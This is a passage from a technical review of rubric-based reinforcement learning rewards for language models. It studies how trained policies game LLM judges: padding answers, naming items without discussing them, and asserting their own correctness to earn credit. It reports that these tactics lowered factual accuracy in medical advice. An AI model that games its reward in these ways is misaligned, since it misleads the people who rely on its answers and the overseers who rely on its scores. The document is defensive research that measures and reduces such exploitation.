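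| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "The blood becomes diluted, so mild anemia is common." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises during pregnancy." |

The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second leaves the reader to infer the comparison between plasma and red cells, and the third only discusses the same topic.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The instructions already told both judges to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to help much. Splitting compound criteria might help more, since the most common specific error, at 32.9%, was to give credit when an answer met only one half of an "A and B" requirement.

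Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges give credit when the required content is missing. They had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion from 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credit it had given before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still gave 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges gave 93.1% and 95.0% of their earlier credit, respectively. Some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, leaving nothing to delete, but crediting them would also be wrong. Fan and Yoon call credit given without the required content "vacuous credit".

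A policy can earn credit by describing its own answer as correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy first learned to imitate answers that a stronger model had written to satisfy the rubrics, then trained on a rubric reward. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers to science prompts contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness, structure or length. The researchers had the same judge regrade those answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, and the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another policy started with the stronger model's feedback on the policy's own attempts instead of imitation. It used such phrases in only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889.

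### A signal for when to stop

Consulting three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then calculated how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

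The logarithms are averaged per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative, and it rises toward 0 as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if given the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues call Δ the self-internalization gap.

The comparison works because the policy can follow a rubric well from the start. On medical questions, the panel scored the untrained model's answers 0.75 when the model could read the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. The policy's rubric-guided answers stayed at least that good throughout training, so a rising Δ means that the unguided answers are catching up.

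With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, Δ peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell. With GPT-OSS-120B, it kept rising until near the end. Within each run, Δ and the panel's reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

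In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, choosing the checkpoint by Δ lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while choosing it by the training judge's reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. Stopping at the right time therefore prevents a decline in the policy but doesn't recover much reward. Δ also can't reveal a missing criterion, because it measures how closely the policy approaches the answers that the existing rubric produces.

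### When the judge is right but the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

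The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

However, the judges working without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none, so they were not neutral. People might forgive the extra length more readily, but none took part in this comparison. In medical advice, the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse than the extra length.

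The contents of the rubrics may explain why this happened. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
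| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids something undesirable | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The additive form shows how little the decline reduced the policy's reward. The share of criteria met in the first five rows rose by 14.9 points, which added 0.902 × 14.9, or about 13.4 points, to the reward. The share met in the last two rows fell by 2.0 points, which subtracted less than 0.2 points. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

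Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including something also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the number of these criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The trained policy seems to make more errors largely because it makes more claims. A rubric can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every false statement the answer might contain.

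The same comparison on HealthBench questions gave a weaker result. Completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42, but the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's own rubrics put less weight (76.1%) on including things, but this can't explain the smaller fall in ratings because neither the training nor the judges who gave these ratings used those rubrics.

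Their evidence doesn't establish that the weights caused the decline, because they never trained a policy on rebalanced rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes such reversals to the sum itself. Training may make a quality worse even when the rubric has criteria for it. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divided rubrics into sub-dimensions and found that scores on some of them fell systematically as the total rose. Tracking the score for each sub-dimension can therefore reveal some of the damage, but only for qualities that the rubric covers.

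A developer could also score everything an answer contains, whether or not the rubric mentions it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a reward that treats the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. It combines recall with precision, the share of the answer's content that is both necessary and correct, using a weighted harmonic mean. With equal weights, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 scores 0.64, while one with a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.9 scores 0.79. The rubric score alone would rank the first answer higher. This reward is no longer a sum, but most proposed repairs keep the sum or something close to it.

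### Using a stronger judge

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B was the most effective change in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It kept the exploitation rate from rising and reduced the drop in overall quality, rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even so, the science policy's answers beat the untrained model's only 37.6% of the time.

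The large difference in how far training could exploit the two judges would have been easy to miss in a test on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, which is four to six points higher.

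GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, since they scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test. Experts might therefore agree with it in some of the cases that count as exploitation. Each setting had only one training run.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a weak judge safer to use. At each training step, their method leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward but keeps at least three criteria. An exploit that satisfies one criterion adds no reward when that criterion is left out. The judge still grades the full rubric, so the method needs no extra judgments.

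In a given step, the program drops the same criteria for every answer to a prompt. Otherwise, one answer might be scored without the hardest criterion and another without the easiest, and comparing their rewards would mean little. The program derives the random choice from the prompt's identifier and the step number, which would also let an auditor work out later which criteria counted.

The method's effect on a single answer can be calculated. Let δₖ be the answer's score on criterion k minus the group's average, so that its lead over the group is u = Σ wₖ δₖ. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

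average lead = (1 − f) u

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) Σ wₖ² δₖ²

Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from an advantage that depends on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

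They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded the policies with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. They tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, the harder part of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
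|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the policy lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points higher than the run with dropout scored in the later steps. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

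Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7 on HealthBench-Hard, slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the important qualities. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried a simplified version of a published method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, and it scored 27.0.

The medical gains may be no larger than chance variation between runs. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 26.2 with half the criteria dropped and 23.2 with none dropped. A second dropout run in the same setting scored 23.1, and no other setting had two dropout runs. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is larger than that variation, but it comes from one run per setting.

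Random dropping works less well when criteria repeat each other. One rubric about an elbow injury in children has two criteria on the age of peak incidence. If each drops out with probability 0.5, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps, and in the rest the policy can still earn credit for the same sentence. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain again depends on the choice of runs, because Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower in the other pair.

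Neither version can supply a missing criterion, since both only choose among the criteria that a rubric already has.

### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France only requires the answer to name Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

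Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers in a loop:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
2. The judge grades the answer. If it gets full marks, another model that hasn't seen the rubric checks that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repairing model changes the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The loop accepts the change if the flawed answer now loses reward and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

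The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. The reward remains a plain average of the criteria. In one test, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.11% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method's rubrics and 77.09% for RubricArmor's. When the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.69%. Other models can use a concrete bad answer to check that a gap exists, but an imagined flaw can lead to a criterion that penalizes good answers.

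They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and compared five sets of results for each. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons and had the highest average on HealthBench-Hard for every policy. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that average rose from 28.91 before training to 30.75 with the best rival rubrics and 32.20 with RubricArmor.

These scores were measured after training, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues call them only indirect evidence about reward hacking. They didn't measure whether the rubric reward and a stronger judge's scores diverged during training. The same model also played the attacker, the quality checker, the repairer and the reviewer, so a flaw it doesn't recognize could pass through the whole loop. A policy trained for hundreds of steps may also find exploits the attacker never tried.

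### Revising rubrics during training

MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon's method, revises the rubric in response to what the policy writes. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit. That mistake is more likely when the criterion says "considers the patient's location" than when it says "asks for the patient's location".

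After each stage of training, MetaRubric raises the weights of the groups of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing a major one. It then proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. It accepts a revision only if the judge's verdicts on held-out answers move closer to a reference panel's and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

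The judge also gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. Only the lowest score counts. The full reward is not a plain sum, because it caps the total when the answer makes unsupported claims and lowers it for padding or irrelevance. A separate reward measures whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the policy's answer.

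Fan and Yoon compared MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with three variants of that algorithm. PubMedQA is a test of questions about medical abstracts.

| Policy and test | GRPO | Best of the three variants | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 72.40 | 76.60 | 78.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 70.00 | 76.60 | 76.80 |
| Gemma-e2b, PubMedQA | 51.60 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
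| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b, HealthBench-Hard | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

MetaRubric's gains over ordinary GRPO reach 20.4 points, but changing only the training algorithm achieved most of them. MetaRubric scores between 0.26 points lower and 1.8 points higher than the best of these GRPO variants, with one run per setting. Because MetaRubric uses ordinary GRPO, combining it with a better algorithm might improve results further.

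The benchmark scores also don't show how much vacuous credit remained. In a test with Qwen3-4B on HealthBench-Hard, removing the checks for content and evidence lowered the score by 1.22 points, while freezing the rubrics' wording and weights lowered it by 3.17.

During training, MetaRubric revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria at least once. Fan and Yoon then trained a new policy using only the final rubrics. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 before training and 13.02 for the policy trained with the changing rubrics. The final rubrics thus recovered only 5.0% of the gain, and 20.7% on a test with dental X-rays. Someone who audited only the final rubrics would therefore be reading a reward that doesn't reproduce the original policy when used alone.

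## How training exploits the sum itself

Most of the repairs in the previous section improve the judge or the criteria but don't change how the scores are added. A policy can exploit the sum even when every verdict is right, because points from easy criteria make up for failing an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, tests how much of the damage comes from this compensation. It keeps the criteria, prompts and training algorithm fixed and changes the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into a reward.

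They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on RubricHub's medical prompts, starting with the usual weighted sum. Each rubric had about 30 criteria. Training ran for 300 steps, and they repeated the main runs with three random seeds.

### Two measures of the same answers

Each medical policy received two scores. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which published work usually reports. It uses criteria written for each conversation, which form a checklist much like the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses a separate set of 34 consensus criteria from physicians to judge whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. One criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set of criteria, and the same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores.

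Training the 4B model on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and saved checkpoints, most of the drop had happened by step 50, with appropriateness down from 55.8 to 35.9, so stopping a little before the end would not have prevented it.

The problem is clearest with the shortest prompts. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The first requires a referral that is urgent but not alarmist and that the user can't miss among other text. The second requires the reply to ask for the information that determines whether the baby needs emergency care, or else to give advice for each likely situation. A policy trained with the researchers'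 alternative reward met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Among the pairs where a judge made the same decision in both orders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 66% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna 94%.

The size of the fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. When scored by Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the same answer 27.5% of the time before training and about 45% afterwards. The policy had probably learned in part to score well with judges like the one used in training, so the 28-point fall reflects both judging errors and the effect of the sum.

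### A fixed rate for every criterion

Leaving penalties aside, the average reward under a weighted sum is

E[R] = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance that the policy meets criterion i. Raising any pᵢ by ten percentage points adds the same reward for the same weight, however hard the improvement was to make.

Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to the right triage decision and to a reminder to drink water. With the same amount of training, the policy could raise its chance of getting the triage right from 30% to 35%, or its chance of including the reminder from 10% to 90%. Improving the reminder would add 16 times as much expected reward. The researchers say this argument is about the objective and does not prove what the training algorithm will do.

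### Groups that pay only when complete

Their alternative, ProRubric (short for protocol-level rubrics), sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, examining the patient and deciding what to do next. A group pays only if the answer satisfies all of its criteria:

Sₖ = Π qᵢ, over the criteria i in group k

Wₖ = Σ |wᵢ|, over the same criteria

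R = Σₖ Wₖ Sₖ / Σₖ Wₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i, either by meeting a requirement or by avoiding a fault. If the criteria hold independently of each other, the average reward rises with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / Σ W) · Π pⱼ, over the other criteria j in group k

This example uses a group of three criteria, each worth 10% of the total reward. The last two columns show how much reward the policy gains, on a 100-point scale, when it raises its chance of meeting one criterion by ten percentage points.

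| Criterion | Chance of meeting it now | Gain under the sum | Gain when grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right triage decision | 20% | 1.00 | 2.43 |
| Lists warning signs | 90% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Reminder to drink water | 90% | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Within a group, improving the criterion that the policy misses most often now raises the reward most. But if the policy met each of the three criteria only 20% of the time, the same improvement in any one of them would add 0.12 points, so a weak policy gets little reward for its early improvements.

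Grouping can't lower the reward for a fault that no criterion mentions, such as recommending a risky and needless test. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, a condition under which the group adds nothing to the reward, whatever else the answer contains.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria carry 233 points, and ProRubric turns them into four groups:

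| Group | Points | The group fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Examination and tests | 36 | leaves out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses jargon without explaining it |

The reward still adds the groups together, so an answer that treats the accident as non-urgent loses 59 points but can earn the other 174 (75% of the total) by satisfying the other three groups.

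In practice, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a paragraph, and the judge returns one verdict for the whole paragraph rather than separate verdicts to be multiplied. ProRubric therefore changes the wording of the criteria as well as their aggregation. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained policies on the same groups with the original wording, adding only an instruction that all the criteria must hold.

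### Edits tested before any training

If the sum rewards easy additions, adding them to an ordinary answer should raise that answer's reward. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change in each reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same words, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
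| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the component scores are summed, an answer that drops the key advice but names one more item scores higher. Grouping removes the reward for naming items, and the failure clauses penalize the needless test.

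The fourth row fits the researchers' account less well. Deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under any of the three rewards, probably because the untrained model's answers already fail most groups, so the deletion removes no credit. Any improvement from grouping during training therefore probably comes from rewarding padding less, since at the start grouping gives hardly any more weight to the decision itself.

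### What changed the result

The main comparison gives the average of three runs for each reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same words, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same words, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
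| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. The lowest of the three runs with grouped criteria (31.9) scored above the highest run with the sum (28.4). The "one overall score" row shows results for the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues, which did as well as ProRubric and slightly better at 8B (47.6 against 45.8).

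None of the better rewards gives points for a single criterion by itself. Strict conjunction does not explain their advantage, since a version of ProRubric that grades each group from 0 to 3 scored about the same. The single-group version matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage. Under that version, all eight answers to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

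None of these policies came close to the untrained model's 54.1. The best of them recovered less than 40% of the loss and still wrote more than three times as much as the untrained model. ProRubric also still rewards extra material. On 35 medical answers, adding relevant but unrequested content raised the plain sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. A longer answer is more likely to complete another group, and each completed group still adds to the reward.

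### What did not

Halving the response limit for the policy trained on the sum made its answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still lower appropriateness somewhat. But length can't explain the difference between the rewards, because the grouped policy wrote longer answers than the sum-trained policy did under the halved limit and scored 7.8 points higher. When the researchers limited both policies to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answer in 83% of the medical pairs where it picked a winner.

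The new weighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalized needless tests. These changes didn't help, but they were mild. In a rubric of 30 criteria with otherwise equal weights, a tripled criterion would still make up only about a tenth of the total, too little to act as a veto.

**The KL penalty.** The researchers trained both rewards with penalties of different strengths.

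| β | Sum, appropriateness | Sum, coverage | ProRubric, appropriateness | ProRubric, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

When the policy was trained on the sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only at its strongest setting, where the policy had learned almost nothing and its coverage was less than 2 points above the untrained model's. Before the test, the researchers set thresholds for ProRubric's lead in appropriateness of 10 points at β = 0.005 and 5 points at β = 0.04. The actual leads were 11.1 and 4.3 points, so ProRubric met the first threshold but missed the second.

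The row for β = 0.01 is the most useful to a developer. At that setting, ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness, a better compromise than with any unpenalized reward in the study.

Fine-tuning the same model to imitate the answers supplied with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, raised its appropriateness to 66.3. Its coverage was level with ProRubric's. The prompts and rubrics therefore don't force a policy to write worse answers, although imitation is a loose control because it gives the model finished answers to copy. At 8B, the imitating model also lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, while both reinforcement learning methods gained about 7.

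### How far to trust the judges

No physician read the trained policies' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts on HealthBench almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, which weighs passes and fails equally), but it fell well short of them on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups. In the one run where another model wrote them, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points.

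GPT-5.6-luna scored everything lower but supported the main comparison: 14.4 for the sum, 20.3 for ProRubric, 22.4 for the grouped original wording and 33.7 for the untrained model. By this measure, rewriting the criteria did not help. The two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%.

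### Outside medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. It compared the four fields using a different measure of appropriateness, based on four general criteria: the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out useless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns come from the edit test and show how much each kind of addition raises the plain sum.

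| Field | Untrained model | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The largest fall is in medicine, where the sum gives the most points for both kinds of addition. In science, naming an item earns no points, because the criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy. The policy can still gain points there by adding correct material that nobody requested.

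Writing doesn't fit this account. The sum rewards unrequested content almost as much there as in medicine, yet the policy's writing improved. The researchers suggest that the policy may have worked new material into the text instead of appending it. But the rewards were similar when they compared the two placements directly, so they leave the question open.

The science results also limit the claim that aggregation alone is responsible. Changing the aggregation while keeping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting the criteria one at a time recovered about 2 points. ProRubric, which does both and adds failure clauses, recovered 7.5 points. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other fields, so the difference between science and those fields could come from the subject or from how the rubrics are structured.

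Whether training on the sum made answers outside medicine worse depends on what a reader wants. In science, the sum-trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused than the untrained model's, and the two judges weighed that differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 99% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90%. Both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue and writing.

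ProRubric does slightly worse than the sum where completeness is the goal. On ResearchQA, its 4B policy scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for the sum, because it sometimes left out niche cases. But its average over seven benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than the sum's.

### The sum or the missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same reversal in medicine and attributed it to rubrics that omit important faults. They described their evidence as correlational and proposed changing the weights or adding criteria as the next test. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports tests of both changes. Changing the weights had no effect, as described above, but adding one criterion to every rubric helped a good deal. That criterion required the answer to address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

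| Aggregation | Appropriateness, original criteria | Appropriateness, with the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the new criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original words (8.9). So a missing criterion explains part of the loss, as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed, and the aggregation explains another part. The two effects hardly overlap, because the interaction between adding the criterion and switching to ProRubric is 43.1 − 36.8 − 34.2 + 26.0 = −1.9. Together, the two changes recover 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost.

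The evidence for the aggregation is somewhat stronger, because the added criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria in the test, an advantage that grouping lacks. By GPT-5.6-luna's scores, grouping improved the result by 7.9 points and the new criterion by 3.6. The new criterion also carried between a sixth and a third of the total reward, much more than any criterion in the reweighting test, so a large enough weight on the right criterion can make a difference even in a plain sum.

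The new criterion also didn't detect missing advice very well. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's unedited answers on this criterion. It failed 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. The criterion seems to help mainly by discouraging padding.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested a case with no judge and no missing criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with two rewards that a program can check, one for a correct final answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, the model learned to keep its answers short while its accuracy fell. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect.

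Liu and colleagues then paid the length reward only for correct answers. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy on two easier tests fell by about a point. The experiment supports the argument about fixed rates, since training favored the easier reward even though both were fully specified. It also shows that making one reward depend on another can improve some results while making others worse.

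*Eat Your Precision* changes both the criteria and the aggregation, so it can't separate the two explanations. On medical prompts, the policy trained on rubric coverage alone beat the untrained model in only 10.6% of comparisons, while the policy whose reward was the harmonic mean of coverage and precision won 68.0%. The harmonic-mean reward also led to higher precision than sums with extra criteria for necessity and correctness. That supports changing the aggregation, but the harmonic-mean reward also checks every sentence, while each extra criterion gets one verdict for the whole answer.

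In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of weighting and grouping the same criteria and verdicts, measuring how often each picked the better of two existing answers. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. All four methods were weighted sums, and no policy was trained on them. The small differences are consistent with the problem described above if compensation matters mostly for answers that training has pushed toward the reward. In the twelve-extras example, a sum with a serious flaw likewise ranked ordinary answers almost perfectly.

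## Combining criteria with conditions and vetoes

Changing the weights doesn't stop high scores on easy criteria from making up for a low score on an important one. A builder who needs to prevent this can add conditions to the sum, transform the scores before adding them, or have a judge combine the criteria.

### Gates on essential criteria

A gate cancels the reward when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses gates to train a model that answers questions about images. Its rubrics separate essential criteria from additional ones, and the reward is

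R = m_content · m_format · Σₖ wₖ sₖ

The factor m_content is 0 if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them (scoring at least 0.5 but below 1). The factor m_format is 0 if the answer gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages. Otherwise both factors are 1, and the answer receives the ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose a question about a bar chart has two essential criteria, giving the right value (3 points) and reading the right bar (2 points), and one additional criterion, naming the unit (1 point). An answer that reads the right bar and names the unit but gives the wrong value would get 3 of 6 points under a sum and none with the gate.

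A person can still read this reward by checking the gates first and then adding up the points, but the point for the unit now counts as 1 or 0 depending on the other criteria. The system also stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers before it applies the gates, so small differences count for more. If every answer in the group scores at least 0.97 on an essential criterion and the best scores 1, the lowest gets a stretched score of 0.5, which counts as partly met. An answer that comes last on two such criteria gets no reward, even though its original scores were nearly perfect, and an auditor would need the whole group's scores to explain why.

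Averaged over 15 tests, the trained models scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The rubrics, the stretching and the gates all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the gates.

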